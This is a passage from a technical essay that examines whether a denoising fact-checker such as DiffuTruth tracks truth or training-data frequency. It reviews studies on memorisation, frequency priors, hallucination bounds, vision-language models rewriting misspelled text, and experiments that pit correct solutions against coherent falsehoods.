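With little training data, the models restored their training sentences perfectly and failed on new ones. In one example, a small model with about 24 million parameters altered every word of an unseen sentence at a noise level of only 0.2. As the training set grew, the recovery rate fell for training sentences and rose for new ones until the two were equal. Larger models needed more data to reach that point.

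A model could therefore restore the 2020 sentence in two ways. It might have memorised its training set and return a stored sentence that happens to give the right date, or it might have generalised and construct a sentence about Rome that no one wrote. If it has memorised, a true claim absent from the training set is as unstable as a false one, so instability wouldn't indicate falsehood. The published results don't show which case applies to DiffuTruth.

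Stability is also an unreliable sign of truth in a model that generalises. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes a stage in continuous diffusion models when attractors appear that have large basins but match no training example, and treats them as the first sign that a model can create something new. This ability is useful for making pictures, but a new, stable sentence about a date can easily be wrong.

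Pham and colleagues caution that a model might recover the words of an unseen sentence merely by predicting each one well from its context, without any basin around the sentence. They keep the term "basin" because the output stays close to the original, and because a well-trained model mostly replaces the words it fails to recover with others that also make sense. They describe the basin as flat in some directions, along which the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. But replacing 476 with 410 also gives a sentence that makes sense, so a flat basin may contain both versions. Pham and colleagues left the study of meaning to future work, and they say that studying factual recall would require much larger models than theirs.

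### Whole phrases change together

The worked example allowed only the date to vary. At moderate noise levels a real model may change much more.

Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, ran text through the same noise-and-rebuild procedure that DiffuTruth uses, though with a masking model. They took 300 passages of 128 tokens from Wikipedia and rebuilt each one 50 times at every noise level. Only isolated words changed when few were masked. As they masked more, neighbouring words began to change in groups, and little of the original survived when they masked most of the words. The groups were largest, at 7 to 8 tokens, when about 60% of the text was masked.

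Sclocchi and colleagues explain the groups with a model of text as a tree, in which a few high-level choices, such as the topic, determine many of the words below. With enough noise, the denoiser resamples a high-level choice, and all the words that depend on it change too.

"The Roman Empire fell in 2020" is about as long as one of these groups. Near that noise level, the model might well replace the entire claim, for example with "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989", which is true and probable but isn't about Rome. The finding comes from longer passages and another type of noise, so it can't establish what happened in DiffuTruth. But the noise has to be strong enough to remove the false date and weak enough to preserve the subject, and for a given claim, no noise level may do both.

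Many diffusion models move further from the ideal by choosing several words at once, each independently of the others. Suppose the posterior is split evenly between "The western empire fell in 476" and "The eastern empire fell in 1453". Choosing the adjective and the date separately produces a false mixture of these two true sentences half the time. Changing fewer words per step reduces the risk.

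Developers also sharpen the probabilities to make the output less erratic. DiffusionGemma's recommended settings end with a temperature of 0.4, which means raising each probability to the power 2.5 and rescaling. This raises the posterior probability of 476 in the heavy-noise example from 0.80 to 0.98. A model that returns the same date almost every time may therefore have assigned it a lower probability before sharpening than the outputs suggest.

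### What self-correction corrects

Several recent diffusion models can revise words they have already written, and developers call this self-correction. If these revisions moved text towards the truth, they would support the argument from the Rome example.

The type of noise used in training determines whether such revision is possible. In an ordinary masking model, the noise only produces blanks, so any visible word must be original. The posterior probability that a visible 2020 is original is therefore 1, whatever the prior. *Neural Continuous-Time Markov Chain* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that once such a model fills a blank, the word stays fixed for the rest of the process. If the noise instead swaps words at random, any visible word might be a replacement, and the model can change it at every step.

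Masking models nevertheless learn, to some extent, to detect tokens that don't fit. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Training-Free Self-Correction for Multimodal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026), using a model that represents both text and pictures as tokens. They took captioned photographs, masked some of the picture tokens, and replaced some of the visible ones with wrong values. Over 2,000 samples, the model gave the original tokens much higher probabilities than the replacements, although its training had scored only its predictions for masked tokens.

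Ouyang and colleagues then let the model blank out and refill its least probable tokens while generating pictures. Its score on GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their descriptions, rose from 0.86 to 0.90, with the largest gain in colours (0.84 to 0.93). This is good evidence that a denoiser can find parts that don't fit the whole. However, the altered tokens were picture fragments with random values, and a false date in a fluent sentence is a much subtler misfit.

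One can estimate how much subtler from DiffusionGemma's noise formula. The noise keeps each token with some probability and otherwise replaces it with a random one from a vocabulary of about 262,000. When half the tokens survive, a given word is about 262,000 times as likely to appear if it was the original as if the original was some other particular word. The ideal posterior therefore favors another word over the visible one only if the other is more than about 262,000 times as probable in that context. In the invented prior, 476 is only 8,000 times as probable as 2020. If each year is one token, 2020 would keep about 96% of the posterior probability. The noise would have to replace about 97% of the tokens before 476 became more probable, and by then little would remain of "Roman Empire".

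*Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the kind of error that does get corrected. Its model learns from both masking and random swaps. In the paper's example, a news story contains the string "haveulhu" and a manager who confirmed something "in an COMM". One step later, these have become "have received" and "in an email". The correction step repaired what looked like random damage, but it didn't change the same passage's reference to a football club's "seventh deaf head coach", a claim that almost any reader would question.

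Perplexity, which researchers often use to score generated text, has the same limitation. It is low when a second language model assigns the text high probability. Li and colleagues report a perplexity of 16.36 on a collection of short stories for a model that can revise any word, compared with 42.66 for a masking model. The improvement is large, but perplexity can't distinguish a true sentence from an equally probable false one.

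Revision can also lead to a correct answer for a better reason, which is that the answer fits the rest of the text. Google DeepMind asked DiffusionGemma to solve 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², giving the answer before the working. The model's leading answer changed from −1 to −15 and then to −25, which is correct. Because it was writing the working at the same time, each line of arithmetic changed which answer was probable. Texts whose answer agrees with the working have a higher prior, so here the more probable text was also the true one. If a sentence about Rome also named the last western emperor, the name might constrain the date in a similar way.

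This is a single example that the developers chose, and their Sudoku test shows how much depends on the prior. DiffusionGemma used about 41 revision steps per puzzle and solved none. After further training on Sudoku puzzles, it solved 84.4% of them in about 11 steps. The model could already revise its answers before that training, but correct grids became more probable than incorrect ones only after it.

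## What a frequency prior is, and where it departs from truth

A denoiser combines the noisy input with its prior, and the noise affects true and false dates in the same way. Anything the model has learned about when Rome fell must therefore be in the prior. The third premise of the argument is that the model has learned that the claim about 476 is true, not only that its wording is common. But a claim can be common in several ways, and some of them don't favour 476.

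### Four ways to count

Imagine a search through everything the model read in training. To find out how common 476 is as the date of Rome's fall, one could count four things:

- The answer alone: how often "476" appears anywhere.
- The subject and answer together: how often "Roman Empire" and "476" appear in the same sentence or document.
- The whole claim: how often a text states that the Roman Empire fell in 476.
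- The usual answer for that type of question: how often "476" comes after "fell in", whatever it was that fell.

In the Rome example, these counts probably favour different dates. Recent web text almost certainly contains "2020" far more often than "476", so the number's overall frequency doesn't explain why a model restores 476. 476 probably isn't the most common date after "fell in" either, since people also write about the fall of the Berlin Wall, of governments and of share prices. "Roman Empire" and "476" often appear together, but "Roman Empire" also appears with 27 BC, when Augustus became the first emperor. The count of the whole claim favours 476 most clearly.

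*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how the counts can conflict. In the example, Chicago is the place that occurs most often with Barack Obama in the training text. A model that followed this count would complete "Barack Obama was born in" with "Chicago", although he was born in Honolulu.

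The frequency prior includes all four counts because each can raise the probability a trained model gives a claim, even though the model doesn't look any of them up. To restore 476, a model has to connect the date with both Rome and its fall. That rules out the crudest version of the rival explanation, that the model merely prefers common words. But it doesn't establish the third premise, because repeating a whole claim raises its count whether or not the claim is true.

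### Recall rises with the number of mentions

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each quiz question, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The language model BLOOM-176B answered about 25% of the questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

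The count is rough. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 documents and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. They also checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. On a second set of questions, people did best on those with the fewest documents, but they had the relevant text in front of them, which the models did not.

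To test for cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, once on the full training text and once after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did poorly on questions that had originally had only a few.

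How often the answer appeared on its own predicted accuracy less well. Across all questions, accuracy rose with this count, but among those whose subject and answer occurred together fewer than five times, the count did not predict which ones a model would get right.

In current models, frequency may affect retrieval more than storage, at least for facts as well documented as those Calderon and colleagues tested. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored nearly all of those facts.

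Elazar and colleagues separated three of the four counts. They gave BERT and similar models sentences with a blank, such as "Paris is the capital of ___", and compared the answers with counts from Wikipedia and the book collection that BERT was trained on. Their results are especially relevant to DiffuTruth because its denoiser started from the parameters of BERT-base.

Retraining the models with altered counts would have cost too much, so they estimated the effects from existing data. For each sentence they compared, for example, the place that occurred most often with the subject and the place that came second. They then asked how much more often the model chose an answer because it ranked first. To adjust for other influences, they used a standard formula from causal inference:

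P(Y | X set to a value) = sum over z of P(Y | X, z) × P(z)

Here X is the feature whose effect we want to estimate, Y is whether the model gives the answer in question, and z runs over the possible values of the other influences. The estimate is right only if z includes everything that affects both X and Y, and no one can check this from the data.

| What the model may be following | Effect in BERT-base | Effect in BERT-large |
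|---|---|---|
| The exact sentence occurred in training | 2.95 points | 4.14 points |
| The answer is the one most often found with that phrase | 12.42 points | 9.27 points |
| The answer is the one most often found with that subject | 18.54 points | 19.81 points |

The exact sentence mattered least, though partly because Elazar and colleagues counted two sentences as different even if they differed only by a comma. In one of their examples, the training text stated that Jayapura is the capital city of Papua, and the model still filled the gap with "Indonesia".

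The largest effect is the least connected with truth, because a model that picks whatever appears most often with the subject ignores what the sentence asserts. Elazar and colleagues included sentences for which the usual answer is wrong. In one example, the model completes "Paris is not the capital of" with "France". Even so, an effect of 18.54 points does not explain most of BERT-base's answers.

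These studies help show what a frequency prior is, but they can't refute the third premise. Kandpal and colleagues measured only how often models gave true answers. People also recall best what they have read most often, and nobody concludes from this that they don't know it. Testing the premise requires cases where the more common claim is false.

### Facts that never appeared

A model can also have seen too little text about a fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of Kalai's birthday. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the date three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

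Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't read a person's birthday can't work it out from other facts. A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how often this will happen. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there exactly once. Then about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source will concern people whose birthday hasn't appeared at all. A model that answers anyway will be wrong about nearly all of these.

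Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error rate that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person, and N is the number of training statements. δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It compares the share of the model's output to which the model assigns a probability above a certain threshold with the corresponding share of the training text.

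With s = 0.20 and 100 million statements, the limit is about 0.18 − δ. With only 10,000 statements, the third term is about 0.90, so the formula guarantees nothing.

Standard training tends to make δ small, so a model fresh from this training should make such errors. The argument depends on calibration, because a model that answered "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question would make none of these errors. Developers can move a model toward answering this way with further training.

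In the theorem, the facts that appear once serve to estimate how many never appeared. This does not mean that models get a fact wrong if they have read it only once. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated learner can come very close to the lower limit by remembering every birthday it has read and guessing the rest. In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), two of the same researchers concluded that there is no statistical reason for models to err on facts that tend to appear more than once, or on systematic facts such as sums.

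A denoiser's prior over dates is almost flat for an unfamiliar birthday. If the noise leaves some trace of the date, the model will tend to return the date in the claim, true or false. If the noise removes the date, the model picks one almost at random, and DiffuTruth would flag nearly every claim of this type, including the true ones. Such facts can't show whether the model's restorations follow truth or frequency, because a model that was never trained on a fact has learned neither its truth nor its usual wording.

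### Where the two explanations disagree

A claim can be true or false, and it can be common or rare. Here, a claim is common if it appears in the training text more often than nearby competing claims.

Suppose a town received its charter in 1321, but an early website misprinted the year as 1312 and most later pages copied the mistake, so the most common claim is false. Suppose the model has also read evidence that 1321 is right, such as an archivist's note about the misprint. The table shows what a denoiser should return if the noise blurs the date but preserves the subject.

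| Type of claim | Example | If the model follows frequency | If the model follows truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common truth | The Roman Empire fell in 476 | Keeps 476 | Keeps 476 |
| Rare falsehood | The Roman Empire fell in 2020 | Changes the date to 476 | Changes the date to 476 |
| Common falsehood | The town received its charter in 1312 | Keeps 1312 | Changes the date to 1321 |
| Rare truth | The town received its charter in 1321 | Changes the date to 1312 | Keeps 1321 |

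The first two rows show that the Rome example can't distinguish between the explanations. Most of the false FEVER claims in the DiffuTruth experiment are probably rare falsehoods too, since hardly anyone but the annotators would have written them. So even a complete count of true reconstructions on FEVER would have left the third premise largely untested.

Real examples of common falsehoods are harder to find than they seem. Many people may believe a claim that few texts assert, and writers often mention a popular mistake only to correct it. A simple search would count a page that debunks a myth as support for the myth, because the page contains the false sentence. Showing that the training text often asserts a falsehood requires searching that text and separating the statements that assert it from those that deny it.

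Frequency also depends on which texts one counts. If gossip sites repeat a mistake and encyclopedias don't, a model may give the true version a higher probability in a sentence written like an encyclopedia entry, even though the false version is more common overall. A denoiser such as DiffuTruth's, which was last trained on claims taken from Wikipedia, might well favour Wikipedia's version. That would be a preference for what a particular kind of text tends to state, though it could look like a preference for truth.

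### Misconceptions and surprising truths

Researchers have mostly studied common falsehoods through popular misconceptions. The best-known early test is TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2022 to measure how models mimic human falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues cite it among the evidence that language models reproduce errors from their training data, which is what one would expect if models followed frequency. They add that developers' later training reduces such errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

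In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn what is true or only what sounds true. They used OLMo3 and Apertus, two model families whose developers have released the training data and many checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training).

Each prompt began with obviously true or obviously false claims and their correct labels. "The Renaissance began in Japan", for example, was labeled "False". The model then had to label a claim whose plausibility was misleading. These claims came from a set of 287 surprising truths, such as that silver conducts electricity better than copper, and a set of 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to "True" and "False", so a badly formatted answer couldn't affect the score.

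Accuracy rose and fell repeatedly over training in both model families, though it should have risen if the models were steadily learning to tell truth from plausibility. Wen and colleagues plot these swings, but the clearest numbers in their text come from a different test. Its worked examples were sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the model could either do the next sum or continue the series. OLMo3-32B got 81% of the sums right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

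Plausibly, the model could do both things throughout, and small changes in training determined which one it did. It is unlikely to have forgotten how to subtract and then relearned it so quickly. Wen and colleagues explain the swings this way, as a competition between general and shallow methods for limited room in the model. The same models performed steadily on ordinary benchmarks.

If the explanation also holds for the test of truth, a model that labels the claim about silver "False" may still have stored the fact that silver is the better conductor. The result would then count against both the view that the model follows only plausibility, in which case it should fail consistently, and the view that it follows only truth, in which case it should succeed consistently.

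The swings could have other causes. If the model became more or less likely to answer "True" in general, its scores on the surprising truths and the misconceptions would move in opposite directions, with no change in what it had learned about silver or frogs. The prompts are also ambiguous, because labels on obvious claims fit the rule "say whether this sounds true" as well as "say whether this is true".

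The most important point for the third premise is that a claim can sound true without being common. Biology texts may state that frogs are amphibians far more often than anyone writes that frogs are reptiles. Because the training data of OLMo3 and Apertus are public, researchers could count how often each version occurs and repeat the test on the misconceptions that are more common than the truth. Wen and colleagues did not sort their claims this way.

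### Printed words that models rewrite

Reading printed text is a cleaner test, because anyone can check the answer by looking at the picture. If a sign next to a dolphin is misspelled "dolphiin", the true reading is "dolphiin", but that spelling is rare, so a model that follows frequency should answer "dolphin".

In *When VLMs Trust Context*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested this with vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. They generated 781 pictures in which a sign or label contained a misspelled word and the scene suggested the normal one. They asked each model to return only the text inside a red outline. All 15 models sometimes replaced the printed word with the usual one, even when the print was clear. The replacement rate ranged from 8.45% for a Gemini 3.1 Flash model to 58.51% for InternVL3-38B and averaged 26.35%.

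The errors varied in the way Bayes' rule would predict:

- Blurring the word weakens the evidence for the printed letters, and all 15 models rewrote more often when Cheng and colleagues did this. The rate for GPT-5.5 rose from 19.46% to 40.20%.
- Covering the rest of the picture in grey removes the scene's support for the usual word. The rate for GPT-5.2 fell from 29.58% to 11.01%, although the printed word itself had not changed.

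Cheng and colleagues also estimated how much more likely each usual word is than its printed version in ordinary language. DistilGPT2, a small text model that was not given the pictures, scored both versions after four neutral phrases. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the lexical preference. The models rewrote 20.47% of the words in the 20% of pictures with the weakest preference, compared with 38.03% in the 20% with the strongest.

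The link remained after Cheng and colleagues adjusted for the model, word length, the size of the misspelling and other features. The gap in probability between the two versions mattered, and after they accounted for it, the probability of the usual word on its own had no clear association with rewriting. This fits Bayes' rule, in which the choice between two candidates depends on the ratio of their priors.

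The association is exploratory, and a correlation of 0.255 leaves most of the variation between pictures unexplained. Cheng and colleagues did not measure the priors of the 15 models, so DistilGPT2's scores are only a stand-in for them.

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, found the same behaviour on printed pages. They shuffled the inner letters of some words, so that "problem" might become "prbolem", and printed the result clearly. Two traditional text-recognition programs, which have almost no language prior, never restored a shuffled word to its usual spelling. Among the vision-language models, the restoration rate was 27.35% for Qwen3.5-4B and 58.63% for olmOCR-2-7B, a model built for reading documents.

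However, Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.00%, so a model can have a rich prior and still report unusual text accurately. It rewrote 11.01% of the words in Cheng and colleagues' test, where the scene also supported the usual word. A prior can therefore determine the answer in one setting even if it has no visible effect elsewhere.

The two studies disagree about long words. Cheng and colleagues found more rewriting as words got longer, from 14.27% for words of four or five letters to 45.02% for words of ten or more. In the model that Lee and colleagues examined most closely, rewriting affected short words and stopped completely above seven letters. The type of damage may explain the difference. One extra letter hardly changes the look of a long word, but shuffling its inner letters changes it a lot. Under Bayes' rule, the shuffled letters are therefore much stronger evidence against the usual word.

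Like a denoiser, these models receive evidence of an unusual original and may return something more usual, though they read pictures instead of removing noise from sentences. Their answer "dolphin" is wrong about the sign, whereas a denoiser that returns 476 is right about Rome.

A defender of the argument can object that "dolphin" is also the correct spelling, so the model may have recognised a mistake and corrected it. This is a fair point about misspelled words, but the same tendency would change the name of a company that really was called Dolphiin. Because the experiments concern spelling, they show that a prior can override clear evidence, but not that it overrides stored facts about history.

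### Correct answers that the prior hides

The evidence so far suggests that models often return the usual answer even when it is wrong. A model that does this might still contain the correct answer, with the prior determining which one it gives.

In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In one task, the model had to decode a word by moving each letter one place back in the alphabet. Given "jogjefm", it correctly worked out the letters i, n, f, i, d, e and l, but then gave the word as "infield" instead of "infidel".

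The other two tasks were counting a row of identical letters and forming an acronym from several words. The model usually counted correctly when the answer was a multiple of ten, the kind of number people write most often, and was almost always wrong otherwise.

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the influence of the prior. One was to add the instruction "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt. The other was to give the model a small amount of extra training on each task, in some runs changing only one layer. None of the answers in the final test appeared in this training, so the model couldn't do well by memorising them.

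| Task | Original accuracy | With the added instruction | After training one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 11.5% | 49.2% | 72.3% |
| Decoding | 31.9% | 34.5% | 99.4% |
| Acronyms | 12.8% | 46.3% | 99.9% |

The instruction is the more convincing evidence, because it contains no information about how to count or form acronyms. It raised counting accuracy from 11.5% to 49.2%, so the model could probably count many of those rows already. It made almost no difference to decoding, though.

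The extra training is harder to interpret, because it may have released an ability the model already had or taught it a better method. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of training on two tasks for which the prior should matter little, multiplying three-digit numbers and writing out a given number of letters. Accuracy improved much less on these tasks. After the training, the model's counting errors also no longer depended on whether a number was common, and the model did worse on longer rows.

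Probes, small networks trained to read an answer from a model's internal numbers, could not find the correct answers inside the model directly. They did well when the same answers appeared in training and testing, but their accuracy fell to nearly 0% on new answers, so the successful probes had learned the answers in training instead of finding them in the model. Two earlier methods for suppressing a prior also brought no significant improvement.

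Cheng and colleagues showed the printed letters "uher" to Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model wrote "uher" in its reasoning, questioned it, and answered "usher". The version that answers directly returned "uher". Across all the pictures, the reasoning version rewrote 37.90% of the words and the direct version 19.46%. Such clear examples of a model replacing a correct reading were rare. Only seven of the 2,343 reasoned outputs contained both exact spellings and ended with the usual one.

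In all these examples, the model could get the correct answer from the prompt, which contained the letters to count or the word to read. The year of Rome's fall isn't in the noisy sentence, so the model would need to have stored it. The results make it plausible that a prior can also hide a stored fact, but they don't demonstrate it.

If priors do hide correct answers, we can learn less from a common falsehood that survives reconstruction than the four-part table suggests. Suppose the false version of a claim is 100 times as common as the true one, but the model has learned something about the truth that raises the true version's odds tenfold. If noise hides the disputed word completely and the model samples from its probabilities, it still returns the falsehood about 91% of the time, compared with about 99% if it had learned only the frequencies. A researcher who looked at only a few outputs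 would see the same falsehood in both cases.

Such a factor would also be hard to see in the Rome example, but for the opposite reason. In the invented prior of the last section, 476 was 8,000 times as probable as 2020, so under heavy noise the model would return 476 almost every time, whether or not it had learned anything about truth. The factor would be easiest to see if the true and false versions were equally common, because the model would then return the true one about 91% of the time instead of 50%. This is a good reason to train models on text in which the experimenter controls how often each version occurs.

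## Whether models favour true claims when frequency is held equal

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on text in which right and wrong answers are equally common, to separate the effect of truth from that of frequency. If the models clearly preferred the right answers, that would support the premise that a model has learned more than usage.

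### Problems solved once correctly and once wrongly

Krestnikov used a program to write 5,000 maths problems with worked solutions, covering arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The models trained on this text alone, so they couldn't have learned the right answers elsewhere. Krestnikov calls the task "denoising" because the text contains errors, but the models are ordinary ones that write from left to right.

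In one version of the text, the errors were random. Where the correct solution simplified 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 15, the wrong one might give 2x + 11, and the next problem would contain an unrelated error. In the other version, the errors formed a coherent falsehood, a set of false statements produced by one rule. For example, every wrong solution that involved multiplying out a bracket used a(b + c) = ab + c instead of ab + ac, so a learner could predict the wrong answers as easily as the right ones.

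To score a model, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the program could have written for a problem and added up the probabilities the model gave them:

share of the correct solution = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution))

A model that copies the training frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many wrong solutions are possible. The more common method compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, which can show a preference where none exists. Suppose a problem has 12 possible errors, the average in this experiment, and the model can't predict which one the text contains. If it copies frequencies, it gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4.2%. The correct solution is then twelve times as probable as any single wrong one, although the wrong solutions together are just as probable as the correct one.

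| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: share of the correct solution | Random errors: pairs won by the correct solution | Coherent falsehood: share of the correct solution | The same, for solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

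When the errors were random, the largest of these models favoured the correct solution by nine points over 50%. Comparing the correct solution only with the wrong one that appeared in the text would have given 77.6%, an excess about three times as large.

Small models give some probability to wrong solutions they have never seen, which lowers the correct solution's share, so the low shares in the smaller models don't show that they favoured errors. When Krestnikov trained models on similar problems without any errors, the correct solution's share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. A slight preference for the truth could therefore go unnoticed in the smaller models. In a second set of texts, where each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution but not both, the preference appeared at 12 million parameters (57.6%) and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

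The models showed no preference for the truth over the coherent falsehood. Their scores were a little below 50% mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast, scoring 54.5–56.8% against random errors and 49.3–50.7% against a coherent falsehood.

Even the positive result, a share of 59.0%, means odds of only about 1.4 to 1 in favour of the truth, which is too little to matter against a falsehood 100 times as common.

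### Favouring what is predictable

Unlike the random errors, the correct solutions are true and follow rules that a model can apply to other problems. They lose their advantage against the coherent falsehood, which also follows rules. The simplest explanation is that the models favour answers they can predict from the problem, whether or not these are true.

Krestnikov tested this by changing how the program chose from a fixed list of wrong answers. In models with 474 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 54.9% when the choice was random. It fell to 43.4% when the choice depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, a pattern the models could learn. But the correct solution was still more probable than the wrong one the pattern selected (65.1% against 34.9%). The saved results can't rule out that the share fell only because these models were less sure of their arithmetic.

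A more direct test of the explanation, which Krestnikov does not report, would use only false solutions, half following a consistent false rule and half containing random errors. If the false rule gained the same nine points, the original preference would have had nothing to do with truth.

One result doesn't fit the explanation well. When a false rule changed only the first multiplication in each solution and left the later steps correct, the correct solution's share fell from 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters to 55.6% at 86 million. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this. In another variant, the problems with coherent errors also included checks that linked them to other kinds of problem. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution won 60.5% of pairs with these checks and 51.4% without them.

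These two results hint that models are less likely to favour a consistent falsehood when it is tied to other material that is correct. This would matter for history because the date of Rome's fall is connected with the dates of emperors, battles and successor kingdoms. A writer who consistently moved the fall to 2020 would have to move many of those dates too.

### Unequal numbers and scattered mistakes

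Krestnikov also varied how common the coherent falsehood was. When it made up 60% of the text, the model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. Pairwise comparison is fair here because each problem has only one false solution. Krestnikov ran this test only on the smallest model, but the result is consistent with the evidence that recall rises with the number of mentions.

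Random errors had less effect. With four different wrong solutions for every correct one, a model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution 20% of the probability, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%. The wrong solutions still had most of the probability, but it was split among them.

This division matters for a denoiser because it returns only one sentence. Suppose ten texts date the fall of Rome to 476 and twenty others each give a different wrong year. Most of the texts are wrong, but 476 is still the most common date, so a model that picks the most probable sentence will return it even if the model has no preference for truth. Independent mistakes tend to scatter, while people who have the right date agree, so choosing the most common answer can be a fairly good way to find the truth. It fails when people copy each other's mistakes, as with the imagined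 town charter misdated to 1312.

Krestnikov saw a similar effect when the models wrote out solutions by choosing the most probable character at each step. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the test problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with the coherent falsehood. Part of that gap may arise because probability is divided among the random errors.

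### Swapped names in Wikipedia

Krestnikov also tested models trained on Wikipedia text, which is closer to the Rome example because a model can't calculate names. In half of the text, a program replaced names consistently, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training, the models gave the true version of a new paragraph a higher probability in only 45.9–48.7% of pairs. They apparently didn't favour the true text over the consistently altered text, though the altered paragraphs were about 28 characters longer on average and too few pairs had equal lengths to correct for this.

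The more important comparison for ordinary facts, between true names and random replacements, gave no usable result. A paragraph with several names has too many false versions to list. A paragraph with one name had about 2,800 alternatives, and even a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the true name only 5.6% of the probability. It is therefore still unknown whether models favour true facts over scattered errors outside mathematics.

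### The claims Krestnikov withdrew

In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov made a stronger claim. He argued that training favours truth because a few rules can summarise many true answers, while a model has to memorise random errors one by one. On this view, a more complicated false system should do worse. The main evidence was that the correct solution won 47% of pairs against one false rule and 79% when the text mixed two. But the correct solution's share of the probability was 47.9% with one false rule and 47.8% with two, so the jump came from dividing the false answers' probability between two rules. In another experiment, storing more constants in a single false rule didn't raise the share either.

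Krestnikov therefore withdrew three claims: that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the falsehood, that models score below chance on coherent errors, and that the preference exists at every model size. The idea of compression remains in the title, but Krestnikov now presents it as an interpretation that the experiments don't measure.

Checking the claims this way makes the remaining results more credible, but they are still one author's work and come mostly from one family of mathematical texts. The main model has 86 million parameters, close to the 110 million in the BERT model that Gautam and colleagues used in DiffuTruth. But BERT was trained on far more varied text, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

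### How a model could come to represent truth

A model trained only to predict text might do so better if it tracks whether the text is true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that true statements tend to occur near each other, as do false ones, because some speakers are more truthful than others. A model can therefore predict what follows a false statement better if it assigns more probability to another falsehood.

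They tested the idea in a toy world where each training example contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are chosen at random. If there are many possible attributes, a model that recognises which kind of example it is reading reduces its average prediction loss by

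H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is a full bit when half the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Even that small saving was enough for a one-layer model trained with ρ = 0.99 to learn to represent whether the first statement was true. The model memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 training batches. After about 7,500 batches, a flat boundary through its internal numbers began to separate true examples from false ones. At about the same time, the model became less confident of the correct second attribute after a false first statement.

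Applied to the date of Rome's fall, the mechanism would work roughly as follows:

1. From the subject, the model retrieves the date it has memorised, 476.
2. It subtracts the date that the text gives.
3. If the text also gives 476, the two largely cancel out. If the text gives 2020, both leave a remainder.
4. A normalisation step scales the total to a fixed length. A large remainder takes up much of that length, which weakens the model's prediction of the next fact. If there is little remainder, the prediction is stronger.

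The model thus has a general signal of whether the text matches what it has stored, which is more than a separate frequency for every sentence. This is close to what a defender of the argument needs. But Ravfogel and colleagues define the true attribute as the one frequent in training. If most of the training text had dated the fall of Rome to 410, the same mechanism would treat 476 as false.

The errors in the toy world are also all random. If a coherent falsehood were as common as the truth, a model might learn to tell the two groups of statements apart, but nothing in its training would indicate which group was true.

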